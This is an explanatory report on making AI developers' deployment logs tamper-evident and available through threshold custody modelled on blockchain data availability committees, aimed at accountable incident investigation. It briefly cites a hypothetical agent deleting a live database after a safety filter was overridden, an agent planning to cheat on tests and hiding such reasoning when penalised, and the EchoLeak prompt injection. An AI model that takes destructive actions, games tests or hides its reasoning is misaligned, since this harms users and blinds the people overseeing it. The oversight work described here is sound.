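# Threshold custody of AI safety logs: data availability committees as a model, and what changes when developers are the custodians

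## Withheld records and the basic terms

A data availability committee is a fixed group of organisations that each store a piece of data and sign a statement that others can retrieve it. Some blockchain systems rely on these committees because storing everything on the chain is expensive. The committee is meant to stop whoever produced the data from withholding it from people who need it. Threshold custody of AI safety logs would apply the same arrangement to AI developers' records of what their systems do. The "threshold" is the number of members who must act together before a statement counts or a sealed record can be opened.

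This report concerns two kinds of record. A deployment log is a running record of an AI system's inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings while it is in use, including use inside the company that built it. An incident record contains the logs, reports and internal findings about one harmful or dangerous event.

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs an AI agent for a retailer. The agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software, has the job of deleting old test data overnight. At 2:14 one morning, it deletes the retailer's live order database. The developer's servers hold the only log of that night, and a week later an investigator asks to see it.

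She needs it because the damage alone explains very little. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) considers a similar case, in which a coding agent deletes a production database, and lists what a post-mortem has to establish: which command ran, which guardrail evaluated it, and whether a human approved it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate logs for each component of the agent, since a filter or parsing code, as well as the model, may have contributed to the incident. Investigators without such logs have to work from whatever other evidence remains. In *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues had only public data when they spent 48 hours investigating reported rogue activity by OpenAI agents, and they could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive information. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*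 includes an outside inquiry from October 2026 with the summary "Model and operator unknown".

### Four ways a record can fail

The developer may hand over the log complete and unaltered. Alternatively, it may alter the log, for instance by rewriting the line showing that a safety filter was triggered. It may delete every copy, or it may withhold the log by keeping the data but refusing to produce it. The event may also never have been logged, because nobody turned on recording or because the command took a route that the recorder does not cover.

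Deletion and withholding look the same to the investigator because she receives nothing in either case, and a developer that still has the log can claim that a disk failed. A developer can also refuse in part, by sending a smaller sample than she asked for or heavily redacted pages.

Several of these appear as accusations in a copyright case over ChatGPT. In July 2026 the New York Times and other news organisations asked a federal judge to sanction OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), adds that, according to the plaintiffs, OpenAI swapped out millions of logs in the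 sample they had requested. OpenAI had negotiated that sample down from 120 million conversations to 20 million, and it allegedly arrived with so many redactions that the court called it unusable. OpenAI argued that retrieving and anonymising the conversations would be a technical burden and would raise privacy concerns. None of this is a court's finding of misconduct. But much of the dispute is about what OpenAI has and what it can search, and the plaintiffs initially have to rely on OpenAI's word for both.

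### Hashes, chains and signatures

Good tools exist for detecting alteration, and they need little computing power. The most basic is the hash function, which turns a file of almost any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a widely used US government standard, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Changing even one comma in a log will almost certainly change its hash.

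A hash chain extends this to a sequence of entries. The hash of each entry goes into the calculation of the next one, so that the last hash depends on everything before it. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for "joined to", a log of three entries gives:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

Here is the retailer's log, with invented hashes cut down to four characters.

| Entry | Time | Content | Chain hash |
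|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:13:50 | Agent proposes to delete the database "orders" | 7c1e |
| 2 | 2:13:51 | Safety filter flags the command; a developer setting lets it through | b4a9 |
| 3 | 2:14:02 | Command runs; database gone | 2f60 |

Suppose the developer publishes the final hash, 2f60, at three in the morning, somewhere it cannot later remove it. A week later the developer hands over a version of the log in which entry 2 reads "Safety filter finds no problem". The investigator recomputes the chain herself. Entry 2 now yields, say, e83d instead of b4a9, which changes the input for entry 3, and she ends up with 91c7. The published hash is 2f60, so somebody has changed the log since it was published. The company Surety has published its hashes this way since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has photographs of its current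 hash in the New York Times.

The hashes must be published for this to work. A developer that kept them to itself could rewrite entry 2, recompute the hashes from there on and present a consistent chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a log of 10,000 events. Checking the chain alone exposed edits at nine of the ten positions they tried, but not at the last event, because no later event carries its hash. It also never exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log, while comparison with a published hash did so every time. The protection starts only at publication, so an alteration made at 2:30 would be included in the hash published at 3:00.

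A Merkle root is a single hash that stands for a whole batch of entries. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a tree in which every node above the bottom row is a hash of its children, and the root is the top node. For the three-entry log, the developer hashes each entry separately to get a, b and c, hashes a and b together to get g, then hashes g and c together to get the root. The advantage over a chain is that the developer can hand over one entry without the others. To show that entry 2 belongs to the log, the developer provides that entry along with a and c. The investigator computes b, then g, then the root, and never sees the other two entries. The number of extra hashes grows slowly, from at most three for a log of seven entries to about twenty for a million. Bindschaedler and colleagues hash each batch's Merkle root together with the hash they published for the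 previous batch, and publish the result. In their tests the whole system took about 48 microseconds per event, and they put the cost of publishing these hashes for 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain at $2.30.

The last of these tools is the digital signature. A signer uses a secret key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it later. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls this property non-repudiation. However, a valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true. If an organisation signs "I hold this log" and deletes the log the next day, the signature is still valid.

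### What a published hash leaves open

If the developer refuses to hand over the log, the investigator has only the hash, 2f60. The hash function's security, which helped her earlier, now prevents her from recovering the text. She could test a guess against the hash, but a real log, with its exact timestamps and pages of model output, is far too long to guess. She can show that the developer committed to some record at three o'clock, so the developer can't credibly claim that no log ever existed, but it can still claim that the log was lost when a disk failed.

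Much current work on agent logs does not settle how an auditor can obtain a log that the operator withholds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for those who deploy agents to set up tamper-evidence and log protection. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that chains and time-stamps a record of every decision on an agent's actions. The system is meant to let "an auditor with the log, the checkpoints, and the public material" verify the record without trusting the operator, but the auditor must already have the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that a public chain guarantees only that a commitment exists. They say that obtaining the contents takes a separate data-availability arrangement between the operator and its counterparties or a regulator, which they leave for others to design.

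Events that were never logged also go undetected. The hashes and signatures on the remaining entries stay valid, and Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no field in a log reveals an unrecorded event.

Hashing fits this problem so badly for a historical reason. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) presents the linked chain as a tool for people, such as inventors, who want to prove that they wrote something down by a certain date. Such a person is eager to produce the document, because without it the time-stamp is void and they lose. After an AI incident the incentive is reversed, since the party with the document may be better off if nobody reads it.

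Haber and Stornetta considered a scheme that would have dealt with a refusal to produce records. In their "digital safety-deposit box", a time-stamping service keeps a full copy of every document. They rejected this as naive for four reasons: the service can read everything, long documents take a lot of bandwidth and storage, the service may lose or corrupt its copy, and it may collude with the client. Replacing the document with its hash solved the privacy problem and reduced the bandwidth and storage needed. Having the service sign the hash with the date and return the result to the client meant that the service no longer had to keep anything. That suited their purpose, but an investigator facing a developer who withholds records would want a service that keeps full copies, and whoever builds one has to answer the same four objections.

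Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, reach a similar conclusion in computer security. Their method protects logs on a machine that an attacker may later take over, but they concede that cryptography can only make deletion detectable, not prevent it. Prevention takes something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They add that a reliable, fast connection to a trusted machine would solve the problem, because the logging machine could send each entry there as it was written. In their setting, entries written before the attacker takes over are safe from undetected changes. The retailer's investigator is worse off in this respect because the developer has controlled the logging machine from the start.

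### Splitting a secret

If the log is sent away in readable form, every recipient can read the retailer's orders. The recipients could store it encrypted instead, but then somebody has to keep the key. If the developer keeps it, the developer can refuse to release the key just as it could refuse to release the log.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to divide a key into shares so that a chosen number of them recover it and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. For example, the key might be the number 12, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever divides the key picks a random slope, here 5, and draws a straight line with that slope that crosses the vertical axis at height 12. At positions 1, 2 and 3 the line has heights 17, 22 and 27, and each holder gets one of these points.

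Two points determine a line, so the holders of the first and third points can work out the key. Their line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step, so one step before the first point its height is 17 − 5 = 12, which is the key. Any other pair gets the same answer. The second holder alone knows only that the line has height 22 at position 2, and lines through that point cross the vertical axis at every possible height. To make the secrecy exact, Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of shares. With the prime 97, a single share fits each of the 97 possible keys equally well.

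If three shares are to be required, a parabola replaces the line, and larger numbers require higher-degree curves. The number of shares required is the opening threshold, t. Shamir notes the drawback that a large enough minority of holders can block recovery of the key. In the example, two holders can block it by refusing, whereas with three full readable copies all three would have to refuse.

### Seven custodians

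In the proposal to be tested, seven organisations, the custodians, receive every log that the developer's agents produce, either as readable copies or encrypted, with the key split into shares. For example, the developer's system might close a batch of logs every hour, compute its Merkle root and send both to all seven. Each custodian recomputes the root from the data it received, stores the data and signs a statement that it holds the data behind that root. Once the number of signatures reaches the required minimum, called the signing threshold, they together form a certificate. The investigator later asks the custodians for logs and checks whatever they give her against the root in the certificate.

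The timing matters because the batch that covers 2:14 leaves the developer's servers at 3:00, quite possibly before anyone at the company knows that the database is gone, and almost certainly before its lawyers have decided which lines they want to withhold. A legal duty to keep logs could also apply, but the investigator would no longer depend on the developer obeying it. To withhold the log, the developer would need the custodians' help. If each custodian held a full readable copy, the developer would need all of them to cooperate. Tas and Boneh (2022) make this point about the blockchain version in *Cryptoeconomic Security for Data Availability Committees*, where one honest member is enough to release the data.

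Searches of the preprint literature, repeated in December 2026, found no published proposal that applies a data availability committee to AI logs. The seven-custodian design and its collusion counts are therefore original analysis, based on sources that do not make this connection. The closest system found is CORDE, which Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. It lets data derived from a user's prompts leave a sealed computing environment only after a tamper-evident log has recorded what is leaving, where it is going and why. A user who retrieves the log can be sure that it hides no disclosure. However, the provider runs the log, and CORDE does not guarantee that the log will be available, so the user may get an error instead. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid causing such errors because they damage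 trust in the service. That seems reasonable in ordinary business, but the developer in the example must answer for a deleted database, and an error message may do it much less damage than releasing entry 2.

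## How a data availability committee works

Ethereum is a public blockchain. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of its transactions, and users pay for every byte they add. To save money, many applications run on layer-2 chains, which process transactions elsewhere and report the results to Ethereum. The operator of a layer-2 chain runs a sequencer, a server that orders users' transactions and groups them into batches. Anyone who has all the batches can replay them from the start to work out the chain's current state, including how many coins each user owns.

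A sequencer can post every batch on Ethereum in full. Layer-2 chains that do this are rollups. Arbitrum is a large family of layer-2 chains, and the posting fee is the largest part of the cost of using it, according to *AnyTrust Protocol* in its documentation. The sequencer could avoid most of that fee by posting only the batch's hash. But nobody can recover a batch from its hash, just as the retailer's investigator could not recover the log from 2f60, so somebody has to keep the batch and hand it over on request. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues, 2025) describes the committee's job as translating hashes back into batches.

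### What users lose when the data is missing

Suppose Ana has 10 coins on a layer-2 chain, and the sequencer posts a hash but never releases the batch it was computed from. What happens to her coins depends on how Ethereum checks that the chain's state is correct.

Optimistic chains, including Arbitrum's, rely on challenges. Somebody submits a claimed new state to a contract, a program on Ethereum that holds the users' deposits. The contract accepts the claim unless a challenger proves it false in time, and the challenger needs the data to replay the batch and prove that. L2BEAT, a group that rates the security of layer-2 chains, describes the attack in *Secure Integration of Alt-DA L2s with Data Availability Verifiers*. The sequencer posts a hash, withholds the batch, claims a false state, such as one where Ana's 10 coins are in the sequencer's own account, and waits for the challenge period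 to run out.

In StarkEx, a system built by StarkWare, each update instead comes with a mathematical proof that the new state follows from the old one by valid transactions. A StarkEx chain that leaves its data with a committee is called a Validium. Its sequencer cannot give itself Ana's coins, because no valid proof of that step exists, but it can ignore her request to withdraw them. She can then take them out herself by showing the contract a Merkle proof that her balance is part of the latest state. That proof includes hashes that change whenever other people trade, so she needs current data to compute it, and without that data her coins are trapped. According to *Adamantium*, a proposal for improving StarkEx, users have to trust the committee only in this situation, when at least one member must publish the current balances.

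Arbitrum and L2BEAT disagree about how much harm a dishonest committee could do under AnyTrust, Arbitrum's version of the arrangement. Arbitrum says the committee can halt the chain but cannot steal, so withheld data "costs you liveness, not safety". L2BEAT says funds can be stolen if the sequencer and the committee collude. *Framework for AltDA Secure Integration on Ethereum*, a technical proposal that builds on L2BEAT's work, also warns that a halt can lead to lost funds on chains that rely on challenges. Arbitrum seems to be right about a committee acting alone, since its members only store data and sign for it. But it is safer to plan for the collusion L2BEAT describes, because if the committee works with somebody who can submit claims about the chain's state, and no honest challenger has the batch, nobody can contest a false claim.

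### One batch through AnyTrust

The usual assumption in Arbitrum is that at least two committee members are honest, so a committee of seven needs six signatures.

The sequencer closes a batch and sends the full data to all seven members at once, with an expiry time that defaults to 15 days ahead. Each member checks that the request came from the sequencer, stores the data under its hash, signs the pair (hash, expiry time) and returns the signature. By signing, the member promises to keep the data available until the expiry time.

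Once the sequencer has six signatures, it combines them into one using the BLS signature scheme. It then assembles a certificate containing the hash, the expiry time, the combined signature and a row of bits showing which members signed. The certificate also identifies the keyset, which consists of the members' public keys and the number of members the chain assumes to be honest. The sequencer posts this certificate on Ethereum in place of the batch.

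Two separate programs check it. The contract on Ethereum checks only that the keyset is one it currently recognises, and rejects the batch otherwise. Every node of the layer-2 chain runs software that checks that enough members signed, that the combined signature is valid for those members, and that the expiry time is at least one week after the latest timestamp in the batch. (L2BEAT's *Arbitrum Nova DAC* gives this margin as two weeks.) If any of these checks fails, the node software treats the batch as empty and continues processing.

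A node that needs the data requests it from the members' servers by its hash. Anyone can query these servers, and outsiders can run mirrors. A member can refuse to send the batch but cannot substitute a different one without detection, because the node can recompute the hash. The members do not vouch for the contents. If a sequencer submits a batch of nonsense, they still store it and sign for it, and the node software later discards anything that breaks the chain's rules.

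By default, the sequencer waits five seconds for members to respond. It gives up once two have failed, because it can then no longer collect six signatures. It then posts the full batch on Ethereum, as an ordinary rollup would, and does the same with the next ten batches before it tries the committee again. Operators can switch off this fallback, but Arbitrum's *DAC/DAS Operations Guide* calls that dangerous in production, because a committee outage would then halt the chain.

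Because of the fallback, a dishonest member who refuses to sign helps push the batch onto Ethereum, where everyone can read it. To hide a batch, the member has to sign for it and then refuse to serve it, and enough other members have to do the same.

### How many signatures are enough

A committee has N members, of whom H are assumed to be honest, and a certificate requires K signatures. An honest member signs only for data it has stored, and serves that data on request until the expiry time. K should be large enough that every certificate carries at least one honest member's signature.

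If H members are honest, at most N − H are dishonest. With K equal to N − H, the dishonest members could supply all the signatures themselves and certify a batch that no honest member has ever seen. If one more signature is necessary, at least one of the signers must be honest:

K = (N − H) + 1 = N + 1 − H

If two of the seven members are honest, K = 7 + 1 − 2 = 6. With six signatures, at most one member has not signed, so at least one of the two honest members has.

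H is also the number of refusals needed to block a certificate. Because H equals N − K + 1, H refusals leave only K − 1 members to sign, one fewer than required. A smaller H therefore makes a false certificate harder to produce but a genuine one easier to block.

With N = 7 and K = 4, the guarantee requires an honest majority of at least four members. Three colluders cannot produce a false certificate, and it takes four refusals to block a real one. With N = 7 and K = 6, the guarantee requires only two honest members, since even five colluders cannot produce a false certificate. However, any two members can block a real one by refusing or by being offline at the same time.

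| Signatures needed | Members who must be honest (H) | Honest share | Colluders it withstands | Refusals that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 60% | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 57% | 3 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 43% | 4 | 3 |
| 5 of 6 | 2 | 33% | 4 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 29% | 5 | 2 |
| 7 of 8 | 2 | 25% | 6 | 2 |

One honest member with a full copy can release the data, as Tas and Boneh pointed out, but AnyTrust needs two honest members because a sequencer can withhold a batch from one of them. With K = 6, a sequencer that wants to hide a batch can leave out the member it expects to be honest and still get a certificate. A second honest member ensures that at least one of the signers is honest. A chain could set K = 7 and need only one honest member, but then one crashed server would block every certificate.

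The number of members who must be honest depends on the committee's settings. The usual AnyTrust setting needs only two honest members, however large the committee is, but Arbitrum's operations guide also includes a committee of five with three signatures, which needs an honest majority. General descriptions of these committees often get this wrong. For example, Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, states in its glossary that users must trust a majority of the members to be honest. Part of the confusion may come from committees whose members store shares of the data instead of full copies, since retrieval then takes several cooperating members. Tas and Boneh cite one such scheme that needs more than two thirds of the members to follow the rules.

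A designer who mistakenly believed that all committees need an honest majority would conclude that a developer controlling four of the seven custodians could certify a log that nobody else holds. With K = 6, the developer would need two more. The four could still block all certificates by refusing to sign. The comparison with AnyTrust is less reassuring here, because AnyTrust relies on the sequencer to publish the batch when two refusals block a certificate.

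### L2BEAT's one-third test

L2BEAT sets a minimum standard for the choice of K and N in *The Risk Rosette Framework*, its rating scheme for layer-2 chains. A committee must have at least five external members, and its threshold must be high enough that no more than one third of the members have to be honest. L2BEAT computes the number of honest members required as size − threshold + 1, which is Arbitrum's formula solved for H. It acknowledges that a high threshold reduces liveness, the chain's ability to keep running. A committee that meets the standard still gets only the middle rating, yellow, while green is for chains that post their data on Ethereum.

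A committee of six with a threshold of five passes because it needs 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 honest members, exactly one third. A committee of seven with the same threshold fails because it needs 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 honest members, and three sevenths is more than one third. L2BEAT gave both examples in the discussion under *The Data Availability Risk Framework* when a commenter asked about the rule.

The commenter had a point, though, in suggesting that the number of members who would have to collude should count too. By that measure the two committees are equal, because a false certificate takes five dishonest signatures in both. The one-third rule is stricter about 5 of 7 because an attacker has more members to choose from, with 21 possible groups of five in a committee of seven but only six in a committee of six. If each member independently had a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt, at least five would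 be corrupt about 18 times in 100,000 with seven members, and about 5 or 6 times in 100,000 with six. Real members are unlikely to be independent, so these figures only show the direction of the effect. In exchange, the committee of seven keeps working when two members are down, while the committee of six can lose only one, so designers of a scheme without a fallback might reasonably prefer 5 of 7.

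Since June 2025, under *The Recategorization*, L2BEAT has applied this rule when it sorts chains into categories, and it puts chains whose committees fail on a separate list called "Others". L2BEAT's *Immutable X* describes one such chain, a marketplace for digital collectibles with a 5-of-7 committee. It was listed under "Others" because its threshold was too low, and was still there when it stopped operating in March 2026.

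The requirement of five external members addresses a cruder problem, which is that no value of K helps if one company runs all the members. In *Keynote*, Kiepuszewski (2024), the founder of L2BEAT, credits StarkWare and Arbitrum with creating the data availability committee but complains about what came after. He had looked at most of the layer-2 chains that store data off Ethereum and found that, apart from a few he named, almost all of them just put it on their own server. L2BEAT can count external members, but it concedes that it cannot set a threshold for how much reputation a member must have at stake, so it publishes the names and leaves users to judge.

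In March 2026 L2BEAT asked for comments on a revised three-stage scheme for chains that keep their data off Ethereum. At Stage 0, a committee or an outside network must attest to the data, not just the sequencer. At Stage 1, a contract on Ethereum must verify the attestations, and a committee needs at least five external members and what the draft calls an "honest-minority assumption". Stage 2 requires members to put up assets that they forfeit if they misbehave, so a committee whose members risk only their reputations cannot reach it. The draft does not repeat the one-third figure, but it presents the committee requirement as mirroring the earlier framework. The revision therefore keeps the test for membership and threshold and adds the requirement to put up assets at Stage 2.

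### The ransom attack

An attacker who can steal the members' keys may not need their cooperation. *StarkEx Validium ransom attack* works through a case based on the first Validium, which StarkWare launched for the exchange DeversiFi. StarkWare, DeversiFi and five other organisations held signing keys. An update needed signatures from StarkWare, DeversiFi and one of the other five. The members had to sign every update, so all seven keys were "hot", meaning they were stored on machines connected to the internet.

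The attacker first steals three keys and copies the current balances from one of the compromised members. Next it makes secret transactions, such as payments to itself. These are valid, so the attacker can rent computers, generate the mathematical proof that StarkEx requires, sign with the stolen keys and move the chain to a new state. The proof shows that the new state follows the rules, but not that anyone else knows the new state. Nobody except the attacker can now compute a Merkle proof for any balance. Finally, the attacker offers to process withdrawals for users who hand over half their money, which they would rationally do if they would otherwise lose everything.

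The K, N, H formula does not fit this committee, because it treats all members alike, whereas DeversiFi's release made two of the seven signers compulsory. If any three signatures had been sufficient, five members would have had to be honest. With two compulsory signers, it was enough for one of them to be honest and uncompromised, whatever the other six members did. But the compulsory signers were the company that built the system and the exchange that used it. If both had wanted to withhold data, they would have needed only one of the five outsiders to join them.

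*A crypto-economic attack on Validium* describes a defence and a way to partly defeat it. The operators can announce an upgrade that returns the chain to its last publicly known state, then carry it out after 28 days' notice. Users' money stays locked for a month, but the attacker gets nothing. But a more careful attacker first withdraws its own coins to Ethereum during the secret updates. When the operators restore the old state, they also restore the balance the attacker has already withdrawn, and because the records of the withdrawal are missing, they can't tell whose account to correct. They have to choose between losing everything and letting the attacker spend the same coins twice. The attacker's gain is limited to what it had on the chain, though it could borrow coins to increase that amount.

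According to the same post, a network of 20 approved nodes with a 51% signing threshold might be more secure than a Validium with eight members who must all sign. This goes against the one-third rule, since the Validium needs just one honest member and the network needs ten. But a thief would have to steal 11 keys to attack the network and only eight to attack the Validium. A threshold expressed as a share of the committee is a good guide to the risk that members agree to cheat, but is less useful for judging the risk of stolen keys. The seven custodians could have their keys stolen too. If they sign a batch every hour, day and night, their keys have to be online, and a certificate looks the same whether a custodian or a thief produced it.

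### What the design relies on

AnyTrust works because of several external conditions that have little to do with cryptography. A committee for AI logs would have to reproduce each one or find a substitute.

A batch without a valid certificate has no effect on an AnyTrust chain, unless the sequencer posts the full data instead. The contract rejects the batch or the nodes treat it as empty, so a sequencer gains nothing by bypassing the committee. The chain's state comes only from the batches, so a transaction that appears in none of them does not change it. The retailer's agent, by contrast, deletes the order database at 2:14 whether or not any custodian signs for the log at 3:00. To get a comparable effect, the developer's system would need a gate that stops the agent from proceeding until a certificate for its record exists.

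Members promise to store the data for only fifteen days by default in Arbitrum. This is enough for a chain because challengers have to act within about a week (6 days and 8 hours in L2BEAT's *Arbitrum Nova* entry, which covers the first chain to use AnyTrust). The expiry check prevents a sequencer from holding back a certificate until the members are about to delete the batch, then posting it when challengers no longer have time to fetch the data. L2BEAT accepts even shorter storage if one can assume that challengers download every batch promptly and keep their own copies. The retailer's investigator, who asks after a week, would still find the log under Arbitrum's default. If the retailer took a month to call her in, she would find nothing, even though the members had kept their promise. Custodians of incident records would probably have to promise years of storage, during which members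 may lose interest, merge or go bankrupt.

Anyone may read the data on an AnyTrust chain, so committee members never have to decide whether a request is legitimate, and they have no good reason to refuse one. Any outsider can check that the members are supplying data as promised by requesting a batch, and can keep a copy in case they later stop. The retailer's log contains customers' orders, and perhaps passwords or security details, so custodians who hold it in readable form would have to decide who may see it. A custodian that wanted to protect the developer could then refuse a request on privacy grounds, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the refusal was conscientious.

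Users also notice at once when data is missing, without the committee raising an alarm. A working chain always has nodes that download the full data, because they need each batch to compute the next state, and the people who run or depend on those nodes have money at stake. In June 2026, when Arbitrum Nova still had its committee, L2BEAT recorded that there was no mechanism for detecting fraud and that only such nodes would discover a withholding attack. By contrast, nobody needs an AI agent's log when nothing has gone wrong. A custodian could lose or delete its copy, and the loss might come to light only when an investigator asked for the log months later. Since logs have no regular users, somebody would have to request them at random as a routine test.

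The calculations with K, N and H also assume that the sequencer cannot choose the members. On an Arbitrum chain, the chain's owner changes the committee by registering a new keyset with the contract. An owner colluding with the sequencer could register seven keys of its own, and the certificates would pass every check. On Nova, token holders and an elected Security Council had the power to change the keyset, and L2BEAT rated the committee lower because a centralised body partly controlled who joined and left. A developer that could replace its custodians at will could get around them in the same way.

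When the committee fails, AnyTrust can post the data publicly to Ethereum, and on Nova this fallback has replaced the committee. *AIP: Minimize Arbitrum Nova*, a governance proposal from May 2026, put the cost of running the chain at about $1.52 million a year, for roughly one transaction every 30 seconds. It also noted that Ethereum had introduced blobs, a cheaper kind of temporary storage for layer-2 data. *Minimizing Arbitrum Nova* confirms that token holders voted for the plan, and on 31 August 2026 Nova stopped using its committee and began posting every batch to Ethereum. Members can shut down their signing servers but stay on the list as "dormant" in case the chain needs them again. The proposal describes AnyTrust as still in wide use on other Arbitrum chains.

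The seven-custodian arrangement has no such fallback. If two custodians refuse to sign with K = 6, the developer cannot post the night's log on Ethereum instead, because that would make the orders of the retailer's customers public. It could stop the agent until the custodians return, but then any two of them could shut down its service. It could also let the agent continue with an uncertified log, which a developer with something to hide might prefer. Lowering K to 5 or 4 makes such a deadlock less likely, but fewer custodians would then need to collude to certify a log that no honest custodian holds.

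## What records AI developers hold and who can obtain them

The seven custodians can keep only what the developer's system sends them, so even if six certify the retailer's log, it might still lack the line the investigator needs.

### What a useful log contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to the airline's practices. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, include the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request, a tool with more access than the task needs, or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible faults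 in how the agent handled its inputs. The agent may overlook or misread information, make a bad choice, or carry out a good choice badly.

The deletion of the order database could have a cause in each group. A developer setting let a flagged command through. The retailer may have given the agent a password that opened the live database as well as the test one. The agent may have mistaken "orders" for old test data. Each explanation assigns blame differently and calls for a different repair, but the three-line log supports only the first.

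The left column of the table below follows the paper's list of useful records. The right column applies the list to the retailer's case.

| Record | What it could settle about the deletion |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Whether the developer told the agent to ask before deleting anything |
| User prompt | What the retailer asked for, and how clearly |
| Outside content | Whether a file or web page that the agent read contained a planted instruction |
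| Reasoning trace | Whether the agent noticed signs that the database was live |
| Tool calls and results | The exact command, the account it ran under and the database's reply |
| Scaffolding logs | What the safety filter returned, and which setting overrode it |
| Versions, settings and change logs | Whether a recent update altered the agent's behaviour |
| Timestamps and identifiers | The order of events, and which session they belong to |

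The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while it works through a task, is one of the few records that bear on all three groups of causes. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the trace contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But a trace does not always match the process that produced the action. The study that reported the cheating also found that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the behaviour. If the retailer's agent wrote "orders looks like a leftover from testing", the investigator would have good evidence, but not proof, of a misunderstanding.

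Some incidents have causes that can't be found in any single conversation. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed a change to the system prompt. A user's transcript would show the odd replies, but tracing them to their source requires a record of changes to the prompt. A month earlier OpenAI had released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends that developers keep a change log for every new version, covering training data, learning methods and scaffolding.

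An investigator may also want to rerun the model on that night's inputs. For that she needs the complete inputs, the same model version and the same settings, including the random seed. She may also need access to the scaffolding code or the model's internals, and the paper suggests that developers arrange this for severe incidents, for example on their own premises. Custodians of logs would not ordinarily hold the model, so even if they preserved the retailer's log for ten years, they could not help her rerun the model if the developer had deleted that version.

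The developer does not hold every relevant record. Users may know which accounts and permissions they gave the agent and which settings were active on their machines. The retailer's database server, for instance, may have its own record of the deletion command and the account that issued it. The investigator could compare that record with the developer's version, but it would not contain the agent's reasoning or the filter's warning.

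### Routine logs and incident records

A deployment log grows automatically, whereas an incident record is written by people who know what the company stands to lose, and only after somebody has noticed a problem. The incident record may contain extracts from the log, messages between engineers, an account of the cause and a list of repairs.

This difference limits what a committee can do. The retailer's log can leave the developer's servers at 3:00 because the system produces it automatically. The developer's analysis of the deletion cannot be in that hourly batch because nobody has written it yet. Once a draft exists, custodians could hold it and record its date, so that a later version could not replace it unnoticed. But they could not make the developer investigate or its engineers write candidly.

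*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also distinguishes what a developer should report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact model and system versions, non-sensitive settings, and basic facts about each tool. The developer would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, and details such as a tool's state before and after the agent used it. This split protects users' privacy, but the report alone is seldom enough to check the developer's explanation.

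EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. From public advisories, the paper could establish that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to catch the malicious input or the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. A better filter might be enough in either case, but an outsider cannot judge that without the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the details of Microsoft's repair.

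Public incident databases have the same weakness, since they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. One of the largest, the AI Incident Database, attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", meaning roughly that its data was skewed. The developer's records might show a more specific cause, such as faulty instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. Developers can analyze these records themselves, but the paper notes that they have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

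### How long developers keep logs

According to the same paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. It kept them for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, or as the law otherwise required. The paper recommends a similar arrangement, in which developers keep logs for a standard period and extend it if an incident needs more investigation. It also suggests that developers could store logs for longer from the start where an agent handles money, has access to a user's accounts or works with dangerous information.

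The weak point is the decision to extend retention. If the retailer spends five weeks trying to restore the database before it calls the investigator, a developer with a 30-day rule will already have deleted the log unless someone there stopped the deletion. The retailer broke no usage policy, so an extension for policy violations would not apply. A developer that wanted to lose the log could follow its normal schedule, which would look much more innocent than deleting the file by hand.

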